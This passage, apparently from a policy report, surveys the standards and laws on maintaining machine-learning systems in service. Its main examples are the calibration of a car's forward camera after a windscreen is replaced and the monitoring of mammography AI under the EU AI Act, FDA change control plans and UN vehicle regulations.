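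| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in December 2024; work on a successor registered on 7 October 2026 |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products | Third edition published in 2023 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Machine learning in aviation | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and safety functions, any industry | Published in January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Requirements to follow TR 5469 | In preparation |

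The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition of IEC 61508.

PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a provisional type of document that ISO must convert or withdraw within six years. ISO first planned to revise it as a two-part specification but now lists both proposals as abandoned. It replaced them on 7 October 2026 by registering two parts of a full international standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 will contain definitions, and Part 2 will contain general requirements for every kind of AI. ISO has left more detailed requirements for machine learning to later parts, so carmakers will probably rely on PAS 8800 for some years.

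The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance, a concept paper, in 2024. It covers machine learning that assists a person or works with one as a team, and leaves more independent systems for later. Engineers can trace conventional code back to written requirements but not a neural network's weights, so EASA asks applicants to justify the training data, the training process and the tests instead. It calls this learning assurance. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on more formal specifications.

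The aviation industry's own standard is late. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the US and EUROCAE in Europe, formed a joint committee in 2019. It first published a list of gaps in the existing standards, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). The standard meant to fill those gaps, ED-324/ARP6983, went out for public comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). At that time SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with worked use cases and a report on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to follow in June 2027.

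For industry in general, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled machines (such as an emergency stop that cuts power to a robot), and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. It also sorts AI technologies by how well existing safety standards can deal with them, with Class I for those where the existing standards are enough.

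TS 22440 is meant to supply the requirements that a technical report does not contain. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 of TS 22440 as a set of requirements to use together with the functional safety standards. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will give examples. The comment period on its committee draft closed in April 2026.

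### Specifying inputs and operating conditions

ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous for the system and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers can remove a known hazard by improving the design or by restricting when or where the system operates. For example, if they know that a detector misses people in yellow raincoats at dusk, they can collect more training images or switch the function off at dusk. Unknown hazards are harder to remove, because they first have to be found through analysis, simulation and driving. The maker sets its own criteria for how much risk may remain.

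PAS 8800 applies the same approach to the AI component. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through the example of a camera system that detects stop signs. The engineers describe the roads, weather and traffic the vehicle must handle. They separately describe the data the network will receive, such as the size and resolution of the images, and must remember to include the camera's angle in this second description.

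Hawkins then derives numerical requirements. The network must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. These figures follow from this project's assumptions rather than from PAS 8800. The assumptions include how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, how many frames the car needs before it acts, and how quickly it can stop on a bad road.

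Even a precise requirement can be incomplete. If engineers pool the frames from all the signs, a detector that finds 19 stop signs in every frame and misses the twentieth completely still scores about 95%, but a car using it would drive past one stop sign in 20. Hawkins started from the probability of missing a whole sign, so the team would need to test that as well as the share of frames in which the detector finds a sign.

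The image-processing stage in the example may also reject frames that are too dark, too noisy or from a visibly damaged camera, and a rejection can put the vehicle into a safe state. Like other input checks, this one would accept a sharp picture from a misaligned camera.

### Setting test and calibration intervals

IEC 61508 sets numerical limits on random hardware failures at four safety integrity levels (SILs), with higher levels for more serious hazards. For a function that operates only on rare demands, the average probability of failure on demand must be below one in 10 at SIL 1, one in 100 at SIL 2, one in 1,000 at SIL 3 and one in 10,000 at SIL 4. By the proof-test formula, the device with 90% diagnostic coverage and a yearly test fails on one demand in 1,140, which is within the SIL 3 limit. With 60% coverage, it fails on one in 285 and meets only SIL 2. The operator can therefore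 use the formula to calculate the test interval needed to meet a target.

That calculation covers only random failures. For systematic failures, IEC 61508 prescribes development methods that become stricter at higher SILs, because nobody can calculate a dependable rate for undiscovered design mistakes. The 2010 edition barely mentions AI, but it advises against using it to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists the changes in the third edition, and those on AI mainly clarify the scope and refer to outside guidance.

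ISO 26262 also sets numerical hardware targets. At its strictest level, ASIL D, random hardware failures must violate a safety goal less than once in 100 million hours of operation. A million cars that each drive 300 hours a year would have fewer than three such failures a year. The electronics must also detect or otherwise control 99% of the faults that could violate the goal on their own. These targets cover only failures of the electronics, so a network that misses a pedestrian while running on perfect hardware does not count towards them. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* excludes the performance of a system that is working normally.

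ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* (ISO 26262-7, 2018) covers planning for production, operation and service, including maintenance. It requires the carmaker to plan the maintenance work, its intervals and the tools needed, but the carmaker decides how long the intervals are. The standard does not clearly cover a loose camera bracket, because this is a mechanical fault and ISO 26262 offers only a framework for considering mechanical parts.

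The instruments that mechanics use to calibrate a sensor can be wrong, as happened with the angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air 610. The 2003 edition of ISO 10012 covers how organisations manage measuring equipment. An organisation first decides how accurate a measurement needs to be. It then compares each instrument with a more accurate reference, traceable to national or international standards, and checks that the error and the remaining uncertainty are small enough for the job. If they are not, it adjusts or repairs the instrument and calibrates it again.

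ISO 10012 sets no fixed interval between checks of a measuring instrument. The organisation must choose one, document how it chose, and review the choice when an instrument turns out to be faulty. One common method starts with a cautious interval, lengthens it after each check in which the instrument is comfortably within its limits, and shortens it after a failure. The same method could work for a car's cameras if workshops recorded how far off each camera was before adjusting it.

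### Monitoring the system in service

PAS 8800 has a clause on operation, with headings on planning, technical safety measures, guidance for safe use, collecting data from vehicles in the field, evaluating the risk those data reveal, and countermeasures. According to Hawkins, it also requires engineers to identify, during development, the requirements that will support safety in operation. For example, a monitor may need a signal that the camera does not yet record, and adding that signal is much easier before the car goes on sale.

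UL 4600 has the most specific monitoring mechanism, the safety performance indicator. This is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the maker has to correct the system or the argument, even if nobody has been hurt.

Suppose a safety case depends on the claim that fewer than one car in 1,000 has a camera more than 0.4° out of line. If online calibration in 10,000 cars finds 30 such cameras instead of fewer than ten, the claim has failed, even if the average error across the fleet is tiny and the crash record is clean. The reliability of this indicator depends on the accuracy of the measurement. If the online calibration itself has errors of 0.2°, it will report some well-aimed cameras as over the limit and miss some bad ones.

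Counting how often drivers take over from Tesla's Full Self-Driving in fog would give a useful indicator of the same kind. UL 4600 does not cover driver-assistance systems, which a person supervises, but a carmaker could still use its method.

EASA's guidance similarly requires applicants to decide what data to record in service and to use it to check that the assumptions behind the design still hold. Applicants propose the target values, thresholds and evaluation periods themselves, as they do under UL 4600.

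### Controlling changes

Under IEC 61508, engineers must analyse how a change could affect safety before modifying a safety-related system. They must then return to the earliest development stage the change affects and repeat the work from there. For a retrained network, that stage is usually the preparation of the training data.

Part 8 of ISO 26262 requires configuration management and change management. Configuration management means recording which versions of hardware, software and documents belong together, so that engineers can reconstruct what was in a given car. For a learned component, the record would have to include the weights, the decision threshold, the image-processing software and the calibration data. Mismatched versions can cause errors, as when the tuberculosis software raised hundreds of extra false alarms with its old threshold.

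IEC says the third edition of IEC 61508 will add requirements on regression testing. A retrained network will rarely pass every old test, so its maker would also have to decide in advance which failures should stop the release.

PAS 8800 goes further, with a subsection on retraining, revalidating, reapproving and redeploying an AI system. Hawkins notes that it also requires engineers to identify differences between the development computer and the vehicle's computer, and to evaluate how they affect safety. This requirement covers the lighter software libraries and lower-precision weights that can make a model perform worse after installation. A 2024 ISO draft lists an annex with guidance on distribution shift, monitoring the environment and modifying the model.

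Change control works best for changes that the maker decides to make. The X-ray software in Aberdeen came from a different company than the AI, so its upgrade would not automatically have gone through the AI company's change process. A windscreen fitter who installs a different make of glass also changes a car's camera images without asking the carmaker. The maker has to learn about such changes from monitoring, service records or an agreement with the other company.

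### Keeping the safety argument current

A safety case consists of claims and evidence, and it holds only under its stated assumptions. Paterson and colleagues set out AMLAS, a method for building a safety case for a machine learning component in six stages. The engineers define the component's role in the system, turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model, justify the data, justify the training, verify the model on new data, and check it after installation in the real system. Each stage comes with a template for its part of the safety argument. If a later stage reveals a problem, the engineers return to an earlier one.

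The templates use a standard diagram in which claims branch into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence, with assumptions in separate boxes. In the stop-sign example, the top claim might be that the detector places signs accurately enough for the car to stop. One branch would rest on a test with a correctly aimed camera, and a box beside it would state the assumption that cameras in service are aimed equally well. When a workshop removes the windscreen, that assumption is unsupported until the camera is recalibrated.

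Paterson and colleagues distinguish safety claims from claims about a model's performance, since a detector with a given accuracy may be safe in one vehicle and dangerous in another. They developed AMLAS mainly for models that engineers train on labelled examples before installation, so a model that keeps learning in service would need additional arguments.

PAS 8800 requires makers to re-evaluate the safety argument continually and periodically. UL 4600's indicators can show which claim to re-examine first. Without them, a team may discover only after an accident that an assumption written years earlier is no longer true.

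### A forward camera after a new windscreen

Take a car whose windscreen a workshop has just replaced. The standards divide the work of making its camera safe again as follows:

| Step | Document | Number given? |
|---|---|---|
| Decide how far off the camera may point | ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 | No, the maker derives one |
| Include calibration in the repair instructions | ISO 26262, Part 7 | No |
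| Keep the workshop's measuring tools accurate | ISO 10012 | No |
| Detect a failed circuit in the camera | ISO 26262, Part 5 | Yes, for hardware failures |
| Notice later that the camera has moved | ISO/PAS 8800 | No |
| Assess a new type of glass or camera software | ISO 26262, Part 8, and ISO/PAS 8800 | No |
| Update the safety argument | ISO/PAS 8800, with AMLAS as a method | No |

The only number in the table applies to the electronics, which a new windscreen is unlikely to damage. The maker has to work out its own limit for the angle.

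Hawkins's requirement allows an error of 1.2 metres at 80 metres, which corresponds to a camera turned by 0.86°. But the detector makes errors even when the camera is perfectly aimed. If those errors take up half the allowance, the camera may be off by only 0.43°. If the workshop calibrates the camera with a target board three metres in front of it, placing the board two centimetres too far to one side turns the result by 0.38°, nearly all of the remaining allowance. The maker's instructions would therefore have to specify how accurately to place the board, and the workshop would need a measuring tool that can achieve that accuracy.

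The result applies only to this imaginary car. The Honda Civic hit its obstacle at 20 mph with the camera turned by 0.6°, less than the 0.86° that the stop-sign requirement would allow if the detector made no errors of its own.

The documents also have different readers. The vehicle standards are written for carmakers and their suppliers, and an independent windscreen fitter may never have opened one. The fitter receives the carmaker's repair procedure instead, so a duty that the carmaker leaves out of that procedure will probably not be carried out.

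### The gap that the National Academies found

The National Academies concluded in their 2025 report that putting machine learning safely into physical systems requires a new engineering discipline. They said machine learning researchers need to consider the whole system, and safety engineers need to accept what is distinctive about learned components. The committee's main technical objection was that training optimises average performance. A network can reach a high average while performing badly in rare situations, which may be the most dangerous. The National Academies therefore want components redesigned to maintain a verified level of accuracy throughout their operating conditions.

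The committee found little in the research literature, standards or engineering practice about how to evaluate machine learning after deployment. Researchers mostly test a model by itself on a fixed dataset, but a car's safety depends on how the whole system performs on real roads. The committee also distinguished between reliability under expected conditions, robustness to small departures from those conditions, and resilience, which is the ability to cope with or recover from the unexpected. Research has concentrated on reliability, begun to address robustness and largely neglected resilience.

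The finding about standards is now somewhat out of date, because it cites a review from 2023 and PAS 8800, which includes a clause on operation, appeared in December 2024. But that clause takes up only about ten of the document's 172 pages, and a requirement to evaluate field risk does not give makers a proven way to do it. ISO's own programme also suggests that more guidance on methods is needed. In June 2026 ISO began work on a technical report called *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, and on another about applying PAS 8800 to automotive use cases.

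### Process requirements or numerical limits

ISO/PAS 8800 sets no detailed limits because, according to its introduction, AI has too many applications in vehicles, with different safety requirements, and the technology is changing too quickly. The document therefore concentrates on how a maker should build a safety argument for its own project.

The track tests support this reasoning. The Civic would have passed under a universal limit of 1°, and the car in the German test would have failed under a limit of 0.3° even though it stopped in time. The right limit also depends on the software, so an update could make a published figure too strict or too lax. A committee that takes years to revise a document cannot keep up with monthly updates.

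However, process requirements have a serious weakness, because a maker can follow every step and still set a bad limit. The Florida workshop's faulty sensor passed every test in its procedure. Without a numerical limit, an inspector has no grounds for failing a car, and a workshop cannot tell whether a calibration was good enough. Outsiders also cannot compare two makers' limits or challenge a careless one if the makers keep them private.

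As a sensible compromise, standards could require each carmaker to derive its own tolerance for the camera's angle, publish it for every model and software version, and give the test results behind it. Carmakers have the data to do this, and workshops and inspectors would get a figure they could check.

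## What laws and regulators require

Laws on maintaining machine learning systems vary by product and place. In the EU, the new AI Act will cover cancer-screening software, but UN vehicle regulations mostly govern automatic emergency braking in cars. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves changes to medical software in advance, while the road safety regulator NHTSA mostly acts after something has gone wrong.

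### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. These include AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, if a product law listed in Annex I requires an outside body to assess the product. The Act applies directly to AI in products covered by Section A of the annex, such as medical devices. Section B covers cars and aircraft, for which the Act leaves most of the rules to each industry's own laws.

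The high-risk duties have not started yet. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, and the EU adopted the change in July 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the reasons as late technical standards and late appointment of national authorities. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) sets out the new dates:

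| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product law can replace some of the Act's duties |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on monitoring after sale |
| 2 December 2027 (was August 2026) | Duties start for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as AI that keeps a power supply safe |
| 2 August 2028 (was August 2027) | Duties start for products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices |
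| 2 August 2030 | Older systems intended for public authorities must comply |

Other older systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly after the starting date. The exemption covers every unit of the same design, including those sold later. If a company sells one copy of a screening system in 2027, it can still sell the same design in 2030 without meeting the new duties. This gives makers a reason to leave an old design unchanged, even when an update would make it safer.

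For cars and aircraft, the Commission must take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes new rules under the vehicle and aviation laws. Those requirements (Articles 8 to 15) include instructions and accuracy, but not monitoring by users and makers, which separate articles cover. The Act therefore does not directly require a carmaker to monitor its pedestrian detector, and any such duty has to come from vehicle law. For machinery, which the 2026 amendments moved to Section B, the Commission must go further and write the duty to monitor after sale into the machinery rules by August 2028.

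### What makers and users must do

Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system's instructions must state its expected lifetime, what maintenance it needs, including software updates, and how often. They must also describe any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce accuracy and, when appropriate, specify the input data. The Aberdeen records show that an X-ray software upgrade can affect a mammography system's performance, so the system's maker could now hardly leave X-ray software versions out of the instructions.

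Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. The maker must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions. The Act sets no minimum figure, so an inspector would have to compare a system's performance with the accuracy its maker declared. The Act mentions backup systems and fail-safe plans only as one possible way to achieve robustness.

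Article 26 requires hospitals and other professional users to follow the instructions, monitor the system and make sure that any input data they control suit its purpose. If they have reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, they must tell the maker and the authorities and stop using it.

Users must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months would be too short for breast screening, because many missed cancers come to light later than that, and the hospital needs the logged scores to measure sensitivity.

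Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires makers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, following a written plan. The data "may be provided by deployers", meaning professional users such as hospitals. But Article 26 does not clearly oblige a hospital to send the maker its patients' later diagnoses, which the maker usually lacks. The Act originally required the Commission to prescribe a binding template for the monitoring plan, but the 2026 amendments replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template so that companies could fit the plan to their organisation.

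The European Commission may excuse makers of medical devices from some duties under the EU AI Act, including those on instructions and accuracy, where device law already gives equivalent protection. It cannot waive Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, or Article 72, which requires providers to monitor their systems once they are on the market. Makers can, however, include this monitoring in a system they already run under device law.

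### When a change requires a new assessment

Under *Article 43* of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". *Article 3* defines this as a change after sale that the maker did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. *Recital 128* gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

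Applied to a mammography system, the definition would probably work like this:

| Change | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| The maker retrains the model without having planned to | Yes, if compliance is affected |
| The maker resets the decision threshold by a method in the original assessment | Probably not |
| The hospital's X-ray supplier upgrades its own software | No, because the AI system is the same |

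The last row describes what happened in Aberdeen, so the rule on modifications would not have applied there. Only the duties to monitor and to follow the instructions could have led someone to notice the problem.

The middle row is not certain, because Article 43 expressly exempts planned changes only for systems that continue to learn in use, and most medical AI is frozen between updates. However, the general definition of substantial modification in Article 3 seems to exempt planned changes to frozen systems too. The Commission intends to publish guidelines on substantial modification, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

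### Planned changes under the FDA

In the US, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without another review, as long as it follows the plan exactly. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, a plan for an AI device should have three parts.

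The first part describes the planned changes and whether they will apply to every device or only to those at particular sites. For example, if the maker of a mammography system expects X-ray software to change, the plan might allow a separate decision threshold between 0.20 and 0.50 for each new version of that software, but no changes to the model's weights.

The second part is the protocol for making and testing each change. In this example, the maker collects images taken with the new X-ray software, uses some to choose a threshold and tests it on the rest. The protocol might require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be at least 80% for sensitivity and 88% for specificity.

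Suppose the test images include 150 cancers and the system finds 135 of them, or 90%. The lower end of the confidence interval is about 84%, so the threshold passes on sensitivity. If the images include only 40 cancers and the system finds 36, the estimate is still 90%, but the lower end falls to about 77% and the threshold fails. The maker then has to find more cases, probably by pooling data from several hospitals.

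The third part is the impact assessment, which sets out the benefits and risks of each change and how the maker will control the risks. The main risk here is applying a threshold to the wrong software version. The maker could reduce this risk by having the program read the version from each image file and score only images from versions it recognises. The assessment must also consider how the planned changes would affect one another.

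A plan like this cannot fix a model that no longer separates cancers from healthy tissue. In the earlier example where only the cancers' scores fell, a threshold low enough to find 80% of cancers would flag about a quarter of healthy women, so no threshold would meet both requirements. The maker would have to retrain the model, which would normally mean going back to the FDA because this plan does not cover retraining.

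The FDA has been less definite about monitoring in use. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices encouraged makers to describe how they would monitor performance after sale, but did not make this a general duty. In September 2025 the agency asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response. Makers of all devices must still report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. A gradual rise in missed cancers may go unreported, because nobody connects each late diagnosis with the software.

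### Software updates and cybersecurity in vehicles

Two UN regulations from 2020 cover changes to a car's software. The EU has applied both to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The US does not use them, because its carmakers certify their own vehicles.

UN Regulation 156 requires a carmaker to have a software update management system. An approval authority inspects the system and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. Before each update, the carmaker must identify the cars it is meant for, check that it works with their current configuration, and determine whether it affects any approved system. The carmaker can release an update to the music player without returning to the authority, but it must return before releasing a retrained pedestrian detector that changes the emergency brake's performance beyond what the authority approved.

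The regulation also requires a car to go back to the previous software version or enter a safe state if an over-the-air update fails. The maker must tell the owner what the update changes, and must prevent driving during installation if that would be dangerous.

These rules would help with several of the failures described in earlier sections, such as mismatched versions and updates that leave a computer unable to restart. They would help much less with regressions, because the carmaker first judges whether an update affects an approved system, and the approval tests cover few situations. For example, UN Regulation 152 tests emergency brakes in good light, so a new detector could pass while missing more pedestrians at dusk than the old one.

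UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, monitor for attacks and report the results to the approval authority at least once a year. It would cover a deliberate attack that altered a detector's weights, but not a camera that had slowly moved out of alignment. Neither regulation requires a carmaker to check whether its detector still works as well as it did when new.

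### UN rules on automated driving

UN rules for more automated cars require some monitoring of systems in use. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant supervision. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, but a later amendment raised this to 130 km/h. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises, and requires makers to monitor and report safety-critical events.

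UN negotiators set a target of June 2026 for adopting a broader set of rules on automated driving in general. The rules would require a safety case, an audit of how the maker manages safety, and track and road tests, followed by monitoring and reporting in service. This would let an authority ask whether the assumptions behind an approval still hold. The rules would not cover ordinary automatic emergency braking, although far more cars have it than have automated driving.

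### Driver assistance in periodic inspections

The EU already requires cars to be inspected at least every two years once they are four years old. In April 2025 the Commission proposed extending these inspections to driver assistance. The proposal's other main changes include annual tests for cars over ten years old and a duty on manufacturers to give authorities technical information free of charge (Gullentops and Hausner, *Roadworthiness package*, 2026).

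The Commission estimates that the whole package would save about 7,000 lives between 2026 and 2050, or roughly 280 a year. The estimate covers brakes, tyres and everything else an inspector looks at, so it does not show how many of those lives the driver assistance checks would save.

The benefit of those checks depends on the method. Inspectors already check electronic stability control by looking for damaged parts and a lit warning lamp, or by reading faults through the car's electronic interface. The same method would find a broken camera or a disconnected radar, but would miss a misaligned camera that the car's own systems have not detected, as in the track tests.

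To find a misaligned camera, an inspector would have to measure where it points and compare the result with a limit. Inspectors do this for headlamps with a simple optical instrument. The camera test would take longer and cost more, because inspectors would need a limit from each carmaker, a suitable target and a level floor. They could get the limits through the duty to share technical information, if carmakers had to include them.

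Cost has been the main objection. On 4 December 2025 the Council, which represents national governments, kept the existing minimum frequency of tests because of the expense to owners. Gullentops and Hausner report that it also kept the existing "scope of tests", but their examples are annual tests and motorcycles, so the Council's position on driver assistance is unclear. Carmakers doubted that the extra bureaucracy would make roads noticeably safer. An EU advisory committee called for a common system of training and certification for inspectors.

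In May 2026, the European Parliament's transport committee voted to extend vehicle inspections to all automated driving systems, according to *Roadworthiness vote a missed opportunity for EU road safety* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a group that campaigns for safer roads. The committee left out the more advanced assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises, which are much more common. It also rejected annual tests for older cars. ETSC estimates that these tests would prevent about 74 deaths a year in the 11 countries that don't have them.

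Under the committee's text, a car with only minor deficiencies would pass without a retest, and the next inspector would check the repair, according to the European Parliament's *Periodic roadworthiness tests and technical roadside inspection (Roadworthiness package)*. If the final rules classed a misaligned camera or radar as a minor deficiency, the car could drive for two more years before anyone checked it. The committee also wants penalties for tampering with safety systems, but these would not apply to a workshop that miscalibrates a camera by mistake.

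Parliament decided on 21 May 2026 to open negotiations with the Council. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 15 June, sets the three versions side by side. By then, negotiators had agreed on little beyond the formal opening lines. One added passage calls for testing to be "relatively simple, quick and inexpensive", which favours reading fault codes over measuring a camera's angle.

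### Crash reports and defect powers in the US

American carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal standards, and they do not need approval before they sell a car or send it an update. NHTSA can test cars, demand information and investigate defects afterwards.

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes under a standing order. Under the June 2025 version, a carmaker must report a serious crash within five days if a system that both steers and controls speed was in use within 30 seconds of it. Serious crashes include those that kill someone, send someone to hospital, hit a pedestrian or set off an airbag. The order does not cover cars whose only relevant feature is an emergency brake, so the carmaker does not have to report a crash under it if the brake in such a car fails to act because its camera is misaligned. Carmakers must also send NHTSA regular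 summaries of injury claims, complaints and warranty repairs, but such a failure would be hard to recognise in them.

When a carmaker learns of a safety defect, it must tell NHTSA within five working days and offer owners a free remedy, which may be a software update. If the carmaker refuses, NHTSA can order a recall, and the carmaker can challenge the order in court.

A car can have a defect even if it meets every standard. In a 1975 case about General Motors wheels, a federal appeals court held that a significant number of failures in normal operation can establish a defect. The court included failures caused by foreseeable poor maintenance, but excluded ordinary ageing and wear. NHTSA could therefore argue that a car is defective if workshops predictably fail to calibrate its camera and the car gives no warning. It would need evidence of a significant number of failures, which is hard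 to collect when the failures trigger no warning.

A recall may not fix the defect. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them an update meant to improve how they check that drivers are paying attention. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update was adequate, partly because cars that had received it had crashed.

### Approval before a change or correction afterwards

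Approval in advance can stop a bad update before it hurts anyone, but it also delays good ones. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends largely on how quickly people would notice a bad update.

Suppose an update has a 95% chance of preventing two crashes a month and a 5% chance of causing ten a month. If approval takes three months and catches every bad update, the delay allows an average of 5.7 crashes that the update would have prevented. Releasing the update at once causes an average of half a crash for every month that a bad version would stay in use. Immediate release is therefore better only if the maker would notice and withdraw a bad update within about 11 months. If reviewers catch only half of the bad updates, that limit doubles to about 23 months.

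On these invented numbers, correction afterwards works well for a car that suddenly brakes for no reason, because owners complain within days, but not for a detector that misses slightly more pedestrians at dusk. Even when reported crashes prompt an investigation, it can take more than two years. NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility in October 2024 and had not finished it by early December 2026.

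Regulators can avoid some of the delay by approving a procedure for changes in advance. The FDA does this with its change control plans, and authorities similarly certify how a carmaker manages updates under UN Regulation 156. This suits routine changes with a clear test, such as a new threshold, better than retraining, because nobody can list beforehand all the cases that a new network might get wrong.

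Approval also does not address changes outside the AI maker's control. A regulator could require suppliers of X-ray machines to announce software upgrades that alter the image, and require hospitals to test their AI on sample images before installing those upgrades. For cars, it could require workshops to measure and record the camera's angle after replacing a windscreen. Both rules would cost much less than approving every update, and they would apply when a working system is most likely to fail.
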